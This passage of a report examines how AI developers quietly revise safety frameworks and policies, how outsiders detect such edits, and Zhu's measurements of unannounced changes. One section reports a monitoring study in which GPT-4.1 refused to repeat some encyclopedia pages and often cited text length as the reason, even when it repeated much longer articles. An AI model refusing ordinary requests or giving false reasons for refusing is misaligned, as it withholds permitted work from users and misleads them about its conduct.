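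Version 2.2 also committed Anthropic to deleting a model's weights as a last resort if it could not protect the model ("In the security context, we will delete model weights"). Anthropic has since removed this commitment. Zhu first classed the removal as partially announced and later as announced, because Anthropic had said it was moving to "more realistic unilateral commitments". This seems generous, since a reader could infer from that phrase that some promises had become weaker, but hardly that Anthropic no longer promises to destroy a model it cannot secure.

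Williams and Freund also point to the loss of Anthropic's commitment to make an "affirmative case", once a model reached a certain level of ability in AI research, that it had reduced the model's risks to acceptable levels. A similar "strong argument" now appears only among the recommendations to the industry, although the Risk Reports may contain some of the same analysis. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguards already in place. They welcome the Risk Reports because these cover some models that the company uses only internally, and because no other developer explains in a structured way why it decided to go ahead with a model. They began with a rather negative view of the revision and became more positive as they studied it.

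Anthropic's list of versions links to redlines for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0, the revision that changed the most. A redline would have shown every deletion, but without one, readers had to compare the versions by hand. Anthropic may have omitted it because a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be mostly crossed-out text.

### Google DeepMind's "sharpened" thresholds

Google DeepMind announced version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025, in a post whose title began "Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework". The table shows some of the changes that Stelling et al. and Zhu found in the text.

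| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold for AI that speeds up AI research | AI that "Can or has been used" to make progress accelerate substantially "(e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | AI that "Has been used" to make progress accelerate substantially "from historical rates" |
| Threshold for cyberattacks | Two levels, with numerical benchmarks | One shared definition |
| Monitoring after release | Draws on four named sources, among them incidents of misuse and continued testing | "post-market monitoring" |
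| Risk compared with competitors | No provision | May help to justify a decision to release a model |
| Oversight | Three named councils | "appropriate governance function" |

DeepMind said it had "sharpened" its capability levels in this revision. Without the "2x", the company could even treat a smaller acceleration as substantial and act sooner.

Both studies focus on the removal of the number, but the removal of the word "can" may matter more. A model met the old threshold if it could accelerate research this much, even if nobody had yet used it to do so. Read literally, the new threshold applies only after the acceleration has happened. A safety framework is supposed to prompt precautions before a danger arrives, so this looks like a significant weakening, which nobody would expect from the word "sharpened".

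DeepMind has also recorded much smaller changes. In March 2025, it added a page to version 2.0 to report that it had corrected a link.

### xAI's four revisions without an account

xAI published a draft framework on 10 February 2025 and revised it ten days later, then again in August and December 2025 and in June 2026. Zhu found no changelog, post or statement for any of these revisions. They contain 88 material changes between them. In 43 cases xAI weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, in 23 it strengthened one, and in 22 it added one. Only one of the changes came in the first revision.

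Stelling and colleagues compared xAI's February drafts with its August version. In February, xAI committed to having external red teams, specialists who try to make a system misbehave, test its safeguards. In August, it wrote only that "we may also provide" qualified red teams or government agencies with unredacted versions of its publications, which does not commit it to any testing. A commitment to notify law enforcement "immediately" in some circumstances became "we may notify". The August version also replaced "would" with "may" elsewhere.

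People expect drafts to change, which could excuse xAI's changes to its February texts but not its later revisions. The December 2025 version required xAI's models to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026, xAI replaced this limit with "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that incorporate "a margin of security". The old limit was lenient, but an outsider could have run the test to check whether xAI met it, whereas the new wording gives no figure to check.

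xAI publishes no account of what changed in its framework, so readers have to compare the whole text of each new version with the last. Experienced readers know this, and there is no incomplete list to mislead them. OpenAI's changelog is more useful, provided nobody assumes it is complete.

### Meta's replacement of a framework under the same version number

Meta changed its Frontier AI Framework without even giving it a new version number, which would have prompted readers to compare the texts. It published version 1.1 on 3 February 2025, and by 28 March a different text was at the same address under the same number. Zhu recovered both files from a web archive.

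The original covered models that would match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models available. The replacement omits the words "match or" and "most advanced", so the framework applies only to models that exceed existing capabilities. This matters most for a developer catching up with its rivals, because a new model that only matches theirs is no longer covered.

Meta also changed its test for withholding a model. Under the original text, Meta would not release a model that gave significant help towards "a catastrophic outcome"; the replacement text has "a threat scenario" instead. Zhu counts this change as material because it alters when Meta would withhold a model. Zhu reports in the summary that two of the nine files replaced under an unchanged label contain material changes, but both material passages in the detailed table are in Meta's file.

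Meta also changed "i.e." to "e.g." in its definition of a "net new" danger, meaning one that existing tools could not already produce. This turned a complete list of criteria into a set of examples. Zhu did not class the edit as material, but could have, because under the study's rule examples do not fix the scope of a commitment as a complete list does.

Two people who discussed "version 1.1" in April 2025 could therefore have been reading different promises without knowing it. Anyone who cites a framework by its version number runs this risk unless they save a copy of it.

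### Learning from experience

The companies' best defence of these revisions is that they wrote the early frameworks before anyone had applied one. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it had learned "a great deal" about the policy's benefits and shortcomings. The change from three-monthly to six-monthly testing is a convincing example, because the company described a specific problem that the old rule had caused. When asked whether Anthropic could change its commitments at will, its spokesperson said that the board of directors has to approve every revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body the company set up to hold it accountable.

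Williams and Freund go further and argue that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and version 2.0 had allowed it to lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. On this view, the old text gave the public a false sense of security, and deleting it made the policy more accurate.

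This is a good argument for revising a framework, but it doesn't justify leaving changes out of the company's account of what changed. A company can say what it learned from experience, as Anthropic did about the testing schedule, and it can't be honest about its constraints without telling readers when it has dropped a promise. Board approval doesn't inform the public either. It shows that someone inside the company considered the revision, but not that they looked at every clause.

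Comparing the texts also cannot show whether a company's practices have changed. Stelling and colleagues caution that a company might strengthen its internal procedures while simplifying the public document, or do the reverse. DeepMind's three councils may still meet, and xAI may still hire outside testers. Conversely, if the critic of OpenAI's first framework is right, the company was already ignoring its promises of independent audits and fine-tuned tests while they were still in the text.

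## How do outsiders detect an unannounced change?

Researchers, reporters and watchdog groups detect unannounced changes by comparing a page with an older copy. They follow roughly the same procedure, though few of them carry out every step.

### Finding and saving the old versions

Outsiders start by listing the pages to watch. The list may be long because companies spread related statements over many documents. In *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models*, Tao, Pan and colleagues (2025) studied eleven companies that provide language models. They browsed each company's website by hand, then used Google and the Wayback Machine's lists of archived pages to find documents they had missed. They found 10 privacy policies and 52 supplements, such as help articles and addenda.

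The list also has to include each page's past addresses, because archives organize their saved copies by address. OpenAI once kept its privacy policy in the API section of its website and later moved it to a general policies directory. Someone who looked up only the current address could miss every version saved before the move.

The next step is to collect the captures. Tao and colleagues used a program called Waybackpack to download each document's timestamped captures. They retried failed downloads up to three times, discarded error pages and duplicates, and kept the first capture of each distinct text. Each version in their data therefore has the date of its first capture, though the company may have published it earlier.

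A saved web page also contains menus, footers and scripts, which companies change often, so researchers strip them out before comparing versions. But they can strip out too much. OpenAI's 2025 exemption for models derived from less dangerous ones was in a footnote, so a cleaning program that discarded footnotes would have lost it.

### Comparing two versions

A diff program lists the words that differ between two texts. The table shows its output for an invented two-sentence policy.

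| Old version (invented) | New version (invented) | Words deleted | Words added |
|---|---|---|---|
| We test every model before release. | We test every new model before release. | none | "new" |
| We will publish the results within 30 days. | We may publish a summary of the results. | "will", "within 30 days" | "may", "a summary of" |

Before marking the words, the program must match old sentences to new ones. Tao and colleagues ignored sentences that were identical in both versions, then paired each remaining old sentence with the most similar unused new one. They measured similarity with a standard Python library, which doubles the number of matching characters and divides by the combined length of the two sentences. The first pair in the table has 35 matching characters and a combined length of 74, so it scores 70/74, or 0.95. The second has 24 matching characters and a combined length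 of 83, so it scores 48/83, or 0.58.

Tao and colleagues counted a pair of sentences as one modified sentence if it scored above 0.5. Otherwise, they recorded the old sentence as deleted and any leftover new sentence as added. The second pair scores only just above 0.5. If the company had rewritten the sentence slightly more, the list would show one deleted promise and one new promise, and a reader would have to notice that they were related.

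These scores do not measure importance. Adding the word "new" barely changes the first sentence, but the company could now argue that it need not test an updated version of an old model. In the second sentence, "may" makes publication optional, the deadline is gone, and a summary replaces the full results. A program that counts edited sentences would count these three changes as one edit.

Ignoring identical sentences can also miss important changes, because moving a sentence can weaken it. If a company moved a promise word for word from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the industry, this method would find no difference.

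### Deciding which differences matter

A program can safely discard changes in fonts, spacing and line breaks, but it can't discard an edit just because it is short. Meta changed the meaning of a definition by replacing "i.e." with "e.g.", and Tao and colleagues noticed that OpenAI had tightened a clause about storing personal information by adding "only". Someone has to read the remaining edits and judge which are material.

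People may disagree about this, so researchers often have two people classify the same edits and report how well they agree. Two members of Tao's team agreed on 92.8% of the edits. Their kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.92 out of a maximum of 1. But they were sorting edits by subject, such as data collection or children's privacy, which is easier than deciding whether a promise has become weaker.

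The researcher then looks for the company's own account of the revision. This may be on a different page from the policy, so the researcher needs to search thoroughly before concluding that the company never mentioned the change.

Outsiders can also ask the company, more than once if necessary. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes an exchange between The Midas Project and Google in February 2026. Google had released an update to Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode that scored far higher than Gemini 3 Pro on a reasoning test. Google's framework requires new evaluations after a material increase in performance, so The Midas Project asked whether it had published any. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. When asked a follow-up question, the spokesperson added that Google had conducted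 additional evaluations. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested to Gallagher that Deep Think had been running on a new model. This dispute was about whether Google had followed its policy, but questions about edits can also require a follow-up. OpenAI told The Intercept about its plans with the Pentagon's research agency only in its second email.

Finally, the researcher publishes both versions, preferably in full, so that readers can check the comparison and see any context that a quotation leaves out.

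### How often to check

Suppose a program checks a page every D hours. A company edits the page at a random moment and reverses the edit d hours later, where d is less than D. The program misses the edit if both changes fall between two checks, which happens when the edit begins within the first D − d hours after a check. The probability of missing it is therefore (D − d)/D, or 1 − d/D.

The table gives the results for checks twice a day (D = 12) and once every 30 days (D = 720).

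| Company reverses the edit after | Chance of missing it, twice-daily checks | Chance of missing it, monthly checks |
|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | 75% | 99.6% |
| 6 hours | 50% | 99.2% |
| 1 day | 0% | 96.7% |
| 1 week | 0% | 76.7% |
| 15 days | 0% | 50% |

Companies sometimes reverse an edit within weeks, so periodic checks can miss it. On 17 October 2026, Meta removed a recently added clause from its commercial terms, according to The Indian Express' *Meta deletes provision after experts flag ‘broad’ scraping permissions for AI training*. Legal experts had warned the week before that the clause would let Meta train AI on material from the websites of businesses with Meta accounts. Meta replied that the terms covered only its advertising and business products and did not change how it used web crawlers. If the clause was online for ten days, a monthly check had a two in three chance of missing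 it. Anthropic's half-yearly copies of its page of voluntary commitments would miss a 30-day deletion about 84% of the time.

The formula assumes that every check succeeds and that the timing of the edit is unrelated to the timing of the checks. Either assumption can be wrong. If a program checks at noon and midnight, one failed check doubles the gap between successful checks to 24 hours. Even if every check succeeds, the program will always miss an edit that a company makes at 1 p.m. and reverses at 6 p.m.

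Outsiders who keep checking a document will eventually find a permanent edit, but two saved copies show only that the edit happened some time between them. For example, the two files of Meta's framework that Zhu recovered show that Meta replaced one with the other in the 53 days between 3 February and 28 March 2025. Outsiders who check at regular intervals will find an edit after half an interval on average, which is six hours for twice-daily checks and fifteen days for monthly ones.

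Records of checks that found no change help narrow down when a page changed. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial monitoring service, shows two versions of OpenAI's safety page, dated 19 August and 5 September 2026. These captures alone place the change within a 17-day window. If ConductAtlas also checked the page every day in between and found no change, the window shrinks to one day, but an outsider would need to see the log of those checks to confirm this.

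### Who is watching

The Internet Archive, a nonprofit library, runs the Wayback Machine, the main source of old copies of web pages. It covers far more of the web than any specialised project, and anyone can ask it to save a page. But it captures some pages many times a day and others only a few times a year, and it does not notify readers when a promise has changed, so someone has to suspect a change and then look for it.

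Open Terms Archive is more systematic. Its collection on generative AI follows 56 documents from 12 services and has checked them twice a day since 11 November 2025. Checking this often misses few short-lived edits, but the collection began too late for many of the best-known cases, including OpenAI's deletion of its ban on military use and Google's new AI Principles. It covers only English texts for the European Union and averages fewer than five documents per service, so it leaves out many pages. The project asks volunteers to add documents and repair tracking that has stopped working. A research group at the University of Bremen uses the data in its own archive of platform policies.

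The Midas Project's Watchtower covers safety policies specifically. People write its entries, which cover broken policies as well as changed ones. This approach can catch an important change soon after it happens. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* reported that Anthropic had deleted the White House commitments only the week before. However, The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules and chooses which cases to write up, so its entries can't show how common silent edits are.

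ConductAtlas covers more documents but is less specialised. In October 2026, by its own count in *Recent policy changes*, it covered 789 documents from 343 organisations, including the phone company Verizon. It promises to check them daily "where we can reach them", so a page it cannot reach may change without any alert.

Reporters and individual researchers add judgement that automatic monitoring lacks. The Intercept noticed that OpenAI had removed its ban on military use from a largely rewritten page. Alnoor Ebrahim found OpenAI's new mission statement in a tax return, which a website monitor would not normally collect. But reporters and researchers tend to notice changes on subjects they already follow, and a dull amendment to a testing schedule is unlikely to interest a journalist.

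### What the privacy policies reveal

Tao and colleagues produced one of the largest collections of edits by AI companies, covering 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplementary documents up to August 2025. The 74 versions come from nine companies, including 22 from OpenAI, 13 from Anthropic and 12 from Mistral, a French developer. The researchers left out the main privacy policies of Google and Meta, which cover too many other products, and used only those two companies' AI documents. They found 3,463 edits between consecutive versions, most often in the sections on what data the company collects and on the rights of people in particular places.

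They also compared the revisions with 18 events, such as product launches and investigations by regulators. Companies often revised a policy around the time of a launch, but tended to take longer to respond to a regulator. OpenAI added explanations of its legal basis for using data a month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish data protection authority went to court over the use of posts on X to train Grok.

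Tao and colleagues call launches and regulators the main drivers of the edits, but they caution that they measured only whether the edits and these events happened close together. That caution is justified because OpenAI published a new version of its policy every two and a half months on average, and AI companies release products so often that many revisions would fall near a launch by chance. The Italian case is stronger evidence of causation because the new text addressed the regulator's complaint.

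Some edits were later reversed, so anyone who compared only the first and last versions would have missed them. OpenAI removed the word "may" from a sentence about aggregating data in its European policy, which made the sentence firmer, and later put it back. Mistral added a promise to keep personal data secure throughout training and dropped it in the next version.

Text that seems to have been deleted may only have moved. xAI moved its section on European privacy rights to a separate addendum in February 2025, and Mistral moved its list of outside service providers to another part of its website. A diff of the main policy would show both moves as deletions, so a researcher has to search the company's other documents before reporting that a promise is gone.

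The study does not show what share of edits went unannounced, because the researchers did not check whether the companies had announced each one. They also left out usage policies. But similar methods work on documents more closely related to safety. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the rules that AI companies set for outsiders who report security flaws. The researchers compared archived versions from 48 companies whose rules mention AI flaws and found 205 changes to the parts about AI.

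### Captures as evidence

A company may deny that its page ever contained the old text, so it matters who kept the copy. The best copies are held by an organisation with no stake in the dispute. Fortune (2026) could rely on tax returns for its report on OpenAI's mission statement, because the company had filed them with the government and could not quietly rewrite them. The Internet Archive is also independent of the companies whose pages it stores. Anthropic's own copies of its old pages are useful, and nothing suggests that it has altered them, but a sceptic could reasonably ask for a second source. A screenshot from an unknown person is even weaker evidence, since anyone can fake one in minutes.

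A capture also needs a timestamp from the custodian, because the company chooses the "effective date" printed on a policy and can change the text without changing the date.

A cryptographic hash can show whether anyone has altered a saved copy of a document. A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. Running the same program on identical files gives the same string, but changing even a comma gives a completely different one. With a secure method such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same hash. If a researcher publishes the hash of a saved copy in January, and a file produced in court in June has the same hash, the two files are the same.

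A matching hash does not prove that the company ever published the text. Someone could write a false policy, compute its hash and publish the hash. The hash also doesn't establish a date unless an independent party recorded it at the time. ConductAtlas displays a hash for each version it stores, which helps a customer check a downloaded copy. But if ConductAtlas keeps both the text and the hash, it could replace both.

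A researcher who hashes a web page's raw code may get a different hash even when the policy has not changed, because the code often contains tokens that differ on every visit. Hashing only the cleaned text avoids this, but anyone verifying the hash then needs the original page and the exact cleaning program.

American courts accept archived pages but usually want someone to vouch for them. In *United States v. Gasperini* (2018), a federal appeals court upheld the use of Wayback Machine captures after an Internet Archive employee had explained how the archive works and compared the exhibits with its records. In *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring* (2022), another appeals court ruled that a trial judge should not have accepted an archived page as beyond dispute without such support. The Internet Archive provides a standard affidavit for this purpose. Since 2017, the federal rules of evidence have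 also let a qualified person certify in writing that an electronic copy matches the original, typically by comparing hashes, instead of testifying in person. A researcher who expects a legal dispute should therefore keep the archive's original record as well as the diff.

### What archives miss

Many web pages contain little text until the reader's browser runs a script that loads the rest. A simple crawler saves the nearly empty page, so the archived copy may show only a heading. Text behind a button or in a folded section can also be missing from the copy. Programs that run a full browser can capture much of this text, but they are slower and sometimes fail when a company redesigns its site.

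A company can also show different texts in different places. OpenAI has a separate privacy policy for Europe, and Meta has separate AI terms for Britain and Brazil. Open Terms Archive runs its generative AI collection from a server in Bremen, Germany, which suits its focus on the European Union but could cause it to miss an edit to an American version. Comparing a capture from Germany with one from California could also make a regional difference look like an edit.

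Some websites forbid or block crawlers. Piao and colleagues collected policies by hand from those that forbid them. For two of their 48 companies, they found no archived pages and had to reconstruct the history of the rules from public announcements, which are a poor substitute for archived pages when looking for unannounced changes.

The Wayback Machine has become less dependable for some sites. Nieman Lab, a publication about journalism, reported in October 2025 that captures of 100 news homepages had fallen by 87% after mid-May of that year. The archive blamed a breakdown in some of its collection projects. In January 2026, Nieman Lab reported that The New York Times was blocking the archive's crawler because AI companies could get the newspaper's articles through the archive. Both cases concern news sites, and neither is evidence that AI companies have blocked the archive from their policy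 pages. But an AI company could also block the crawler, and anyone who relies on the Wayback Machine alone would then have no old copy to compare.

The simplest protection is to save copies in several places before anything changes. A researcher can save a page to the Wayback Machine, keep their own copy of the file, and publish its hash.

### False alarms

A difference between two captures may come from a change in the page's layout. On 5 September 2026, ConductAtlas reported that OpenAI had removed links to several system cards (reports on the testing of its models) and other technical documents from its safety page. But ConductAtlas noted in the same alert that OpenAI had added a "Load more" button to the list, so the missing documents were probably still there for anyone who clicked it. ConductAtlas rated the change low in severity, but a reader who saw only the word "removal" could easily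 have thought that OpenAI had withdrawn its safety reports.

People can also raise a false alarm by reading a new policy without checking the old one. After OpenAI updated its usage policy on 29 October 2025, social media posts soon claimed, wrongly, that ChatGPT would no longer give medical or legal advice. The new policy forbade "tailored advice that requires a license" unless a licensed professional was suitably involved, but The Verge pointed out that the previous policy had contained nearly the same rule. It barred tailored legal, medical or financial advice unless a qualified professional reviewed it and the recipient learned that AI had helped to produce it. Karan Singhal, who led OpenAI's work on health, said that the claim was untrue and that the model's behaviour had not changed.

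OpenAI had actually merged separate sets of rules for different products into one list. It dropped the explicit requirement to disclose the use of AI, so the most noticeable difference between the old and new rules was a loosening, the opposite of what the posts claimed. Comparing the new page with the old one would have corrected the error in minutes.

### Inferring a policy from a model's refusals

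The posts about ChatGPT also confused a rule for users with the model's behaviour. Researchers can find out whether a model has stopped answering certain questions by asking it the same questions repeatedly. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) presents AI Watchman, a system built to do this. It can detect changes in how a company restricts its models even if the company has published nothing about them.

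Dai and colleagues collected 3,121 Wikipedia pages related to 421 topics, most of them from the Pew Research Center's list of public issues. They fixed the version of each page so that later edits could not affect the results. Every two weeks, their system asks OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek to repeat each page. It counts a reply as a refusal if it contains an error code or a phrase such as "I can't comply with". Each week, it also submits the pages to OpenAI's moderation tool, a separate filter for harmful content.

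The models rarely refused. GPT-4.1 refused for 3.9% of the pages, GPT-5 for 1.2%, and DeepSeek for 2.5% in English and 2.7% in Chinese. The lower figure for GPT-5 fits OpenAI's announcement that the model would refuse less often, which is some evidence that the method works.

Dai and colleagues also found shifts that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusals on the topic of Israel's global image rose from 20% to 60%, with no similar rise for GPT-5. In early September, GPT-5's refusals on abortion rose from zero to 20%. This second rise came from only two pages, "History of abortion" and "Medical abortion", so a little random variation could have produced it.

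Language models can give different answers to the same question, so the researchers repeated some requests 100 times each to GPT-4.1, which had also begun refusing more pages on abortion. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated page used for comparison. It explicitly refused "Abortion" 88 times and avoided repeating the page the other 12 times. These results are unlikely to be a fluke. But GPT-4.1 also refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had not refused that page in the regular checks, so a single check can miss a strong tendency to refuse. The researchers ran the repetitions only after refusals rose, so they have no equally precise measurement from before. They conclude that refusals on abortion "did likely increase", which seems about right.

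Single checks are particularly unreliable for GPT-4.1. For 5.55% of the pages, it answered on some attempts and refused on others, a larger share than it refused on average. Its explanations for refusing also help little. It cited the length of the text in 69.8% of its refusals, including for an article about the persecution of Uyghurs in China, although it repeated more than 380 longer articles.

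Even a real increase in refusals might not come from a new policy, since the company could have updated the model for another reason or adjusted a filter with unintended effects. The method also cannot detect changes to most commitments in a safety framework, because promises to test models before release or protect their weights don't affect whether a chatbot will repeat an encyclopedia article.

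Dai and colleagues note that Texas legislators passed a bill against abortion medication on 3 September 2025, but say they can only speculate about a connection. The dates are weak evidence either way, because the system labels each batch of answers with the day it finished. A full round of questions takes about ten days, so some of the refusals dated 2 September may have come from late August.

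## How much of the change in safety frameworks goes unannounced?

Companies' own accounts of their safety framework revisions leave out 30% of the material changes, according to Zhu's preprint *Silent Revision*, apparently the only systematic measurement so far. The figure rises to 64% if it includes changes that the company mentioned too vaguely for a reader to tell what had happened. Zhu posted the preprint in September 2026 and revised it in November after recoding much of the data, which lowered the first figure from 53% but barely changed the second.

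### How the study counts changes

The study covers twelve developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. Zhu collected 43 of their framework files, including translations and files that a developer replaced without changing the label, along with every changelog, redline and announcement. Five of the developers never issued a second numbered or dated version. The other seven made nineteen revisions, and Zhu traced twelve of these commitment by commitment. The companies gave some account of the changes in eight of those twelve. The other four were all xAI's, and it gave no account of them.

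For each revision, Zhu listed the commitments in the old version and looked for the passage in the new one that covered the same subject, even if the company had moved or renumbered it. Zhu then labelled each old commitment as retained, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated. Commitments that became stronger in one respect and weaker in another counted as weakened. Finally, Zhu searched the new version for commitments with no predecessor and labelled them as added. This produced 710 rows.

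Only changes that meet one of the six tests of materiality, such as a change in scope or in who has to act, count towards the rate. Zhu considered and rejected simpler methods. Counting every edit would have included punctuation changes along with changes to commitments. Checking only whether "will" had become "may" would have missed most of the material changes, which concern scope, actors and consequences. Zhu could also have scored each version against a fixed list of criteria, as Stelling and colleagues did, but that measures how good a framework is and misses changes to any commitment the list doesn't cover.

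Zhu then compared each material change with the company's account and coded it as announced, partially announced (mentioned without its direction or substance) or silent. There are two versions of the silent revision rate:

- Strict rate = (partially announced + silent) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

OpenAI's 2025 revision of its Preparedness Framework contained 42 material changes. OpenAI announced 18, partially announced 14 and did not mention 10. Counting the partially announced changes as unannounced gives a strict rate of 57% (24 of 42). Counting only the changes OpenAI did not mention gives a lenient rate of 24% (10 of 42).

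Which rate is better depends on the reader. The strict rate suits someone who reads only the changelog, since they learn little from a line saying that a company has "adjusted" its testing schedule. The lenient rate is fairer for a researcher who has both versions open and can use the same line to find the right paragraph.

### The overall rates

The eight revisions with an account contain 392 material changes. The companies announced 140 of these properly, half-announced 134 and left out 118, which is close to a third each. The strict reading counts half-announced changes as silent, so 252 changes, or 64%, are silent (95% confidence interval 59% to 69%). The lenient reading counts only the 118 omitted changes as silent, or 30% (95% confidence interval 26% to 35%).

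The intervals are probably too narrow. The formula treats the 392 changes as independent, but they come from only eight revisions, and whoever writes a changelog uses the same level of detail throughout. The changes therefore provide much less information about how companies behave than 392 separate decisions would.

Zhu leaves xAI out of both rates. This is reasonable for measuring how complete companies' accounts of their changes are, but it makes the industry look more open than it is, because a company that explains nothing is left out. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% (340 of 480) and the lenient rate to 43% (206 of 480).

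### Do the changes weaken the frameworks?

Of the changes to existing commitments, 75% weakened, removed or relocated them. In the September version the share was 77%, with an interval of 72% to 81%. It stayed between 70% and 79% whichever company Zhu left out, so the result does not depend on one bad revision. It doesn't depend on the rule for mixed changes either, because excluding those changes from the September data reduced the share only to 73%.

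But these figures exclude new commitments. The September data contain 299 material changes to existing commitments, 229 of them weakenings in this broad sense, and 174 additions. Weakenings therefore make up about three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments, but only 48% of all changes if additions are counted too. Meta's 2026 revision alone added 57 commitments. The additions do not cancel out the weakenings, since a company can add ten promises about paperwork and drop one about withholding a dangerous model.

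Additions also affect the silent revision rate. In September, 257 changes were silent on the strict reading: 135 weakenings, 25 strengthenings and 97 new commitments that the company had not properly mentioned. New commitments were therefore over a third of the silent changes. For anyone worried about companies quietly loosening their rules, a better figure is the share of silent weakenings, which was 35% of all the material changes with an account.

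Other evaluators have also found weakening. Stelling and colleagues concluded that some commitments had weakened "without clear justification", though Zhu used examples from their work to calibrate the coding, so the two studies are not fully independent. Evaluators for the July 2026 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened earlier commitments, according to WBUR's *Left to self-police, AI companies weaken safety commitments, study finds* (2026). They described the companies as "moving the goalposts". The index supports Zhu's finding that commitments have weakened, but it did not measure how much of the change the companies had announced.

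### Do companies hide weakenings more than strengthenings?

On the strict reading, 70% of weakenings are unannounced, compared with 52% of strengthenings. The odds of being unannounced are therefore about twice as high for a weakening (70 to 30, or 2.3) as for a strengthening (52 to 48, or 1.1).

This difference disappears on the lenient reading, where the odds ratio falls to 1.15 (1 would mean no difference) and the p-value is 0.74. If companies treated weakenings and strengthenings alike, chance would produce a gap at least this large about three-quarters of the time. So there is no good evidence that companies are more likely to omit a weakening entirely than a strengthening. They are more likely to mention a weakening without saying that it is one, as when DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" a threshold from which it had removed a number.

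The lenient result rules out the simplest version of the accusation against the companies, that the study caught them deleting promises and listing only improvements. It doesn't prove that the two rates are equal, because the September data had only 50 strengthenings with an account, against 181 weakenings.

Zhu also checked whether the strict difference appeared within individual revisions, because one company with many weakenings and a poor changelog could have produced the overall difference. In September, weakenings were silent more often than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions. The exception was Anthropic's version 2.0, where 45% of weakenings and 58% of strengthenings were silent. Several of these comparisons rest on very few cases. OpenAI's revision had two strengthenings, one of them silent, and Anthropic's version 3.0 had three. If each revision were equally likely to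 go either way, there would be a 3.5% chance of weakenings being silent more often in at least seven of the eight.

### Differences between companies

The table gives the strict rate for each revision in the September version, with the length of the company's account and the number of separate items in it.

| Revision | Material changes | Strict rate (95% interval) | Words in account | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
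| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 76 | 57% (45–67%) | 4,710 | 11 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 73% (63–82%) | 14,274 | 3 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 41 | 61% (46–74%) | 1,971 | 12 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 30 | 73% (56–86%) | 863 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 56% (37–72%) | 358 | 6 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 80 | 69% (58–78%) | 1,353 | 7 |
| Microsoft, 2025 to 2026 | 21 | 81% (60–92%) | 291 | 6 |
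| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 22 | 77% (57–90%) | 2,139 | 3 |

In September, OpenAI had the lowest rate, at 61%, and Microsoft the highest, at 81%. Their intervals overlap considerably, so the table is a poor basis for ranking companies. Anthropic's two revisions differ by 16 points and DeepMind's by 17, nearly as much as the 20-point gap between OpenAI and Microsoft. No company fully announced even half of its changes, which is more informative than any ranking.

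The rates also vary by subject. In the September data, companies failed to identify 77% of changes to governance commitments, such as who approves a release, and 52% of changes to which dangers they test for. The intervals are wide and Zhu draws no conclusion from these differences, but the order makes sense because few outsiders would ask about a renamed committee, while a company would find it hard not to announce that it had dropped a whole category of danger.

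### Does a better changelog reduce silence?

Five of the eight revisions had an itemised changelog, and three had only an announcement in prose. In the September data, the strict rate was 63% for the itemised group and 74% for the prose group. To test whether chance could explain the gap, Zhu reassigned the "prose" label to every possible set of three revisions. Four of the 56 sets, including the real one, gave a gap at least as large as the one observed, so the p-value is 0.071. A cruder test that treated every change as independent gave 0.041, below the usual cutoff of 0.05, but changes within one revision are not independent. In November the gap narrowed to eight points, and Zhu concluded that eight revisions were too few to distinguish it from chance.

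Longer accounts did not reliably identify a larger share of the changes. Anthropic wrote over 14,000 words about version 3.0 and left 73% of the changes unidentified, while DeepMind wrote 358 words about version 3.1 and left 56% unidentified. Across the eight revisions, the rank correlation between the word count and the strict rate was −0.17, where −1 would mean that the rate always fell as the word count rose.

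The number of separate items in the account had a stronger correlation, −0.58, and the November version still reports that silence falls as items increase. The idea is plausible, since writing a list makes someone think about what belongs on it, and it supports Zhu's proposal that the law should require companies to list their changes. But with only eight revisions, a rank correlation has to reach about ±0.74 to pass the usual test of significance. A company that lists twelve items for forty changes is also not obviously more thorough than one that lists six for twenty, and when Zhu divides the number of items by the number of material changes, the correlation shrinks to −0.17.

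### Before and after January 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a justification when they materially modify a framework. In Zhu's September data, the strict rate was 61% for the three revisions completed before that date (90 of 147 changes) and 71% for the five completed afterwards (167 of 236). The share of weakenings hardly changed, from 78% to 76%.

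However, the law may not have caused more changes to go unannounced, because the two periods cover different companies. Only Anthropic and DeepMind appear in both. The unannounced share of Anthropic's changes rose from 57% to 73%, while DeepMind's fell from 73% to 56%. The data show only that the overall share did not obviously fall once the law was in force, and Zhu makes no causal claim.

### Why redlines score zero

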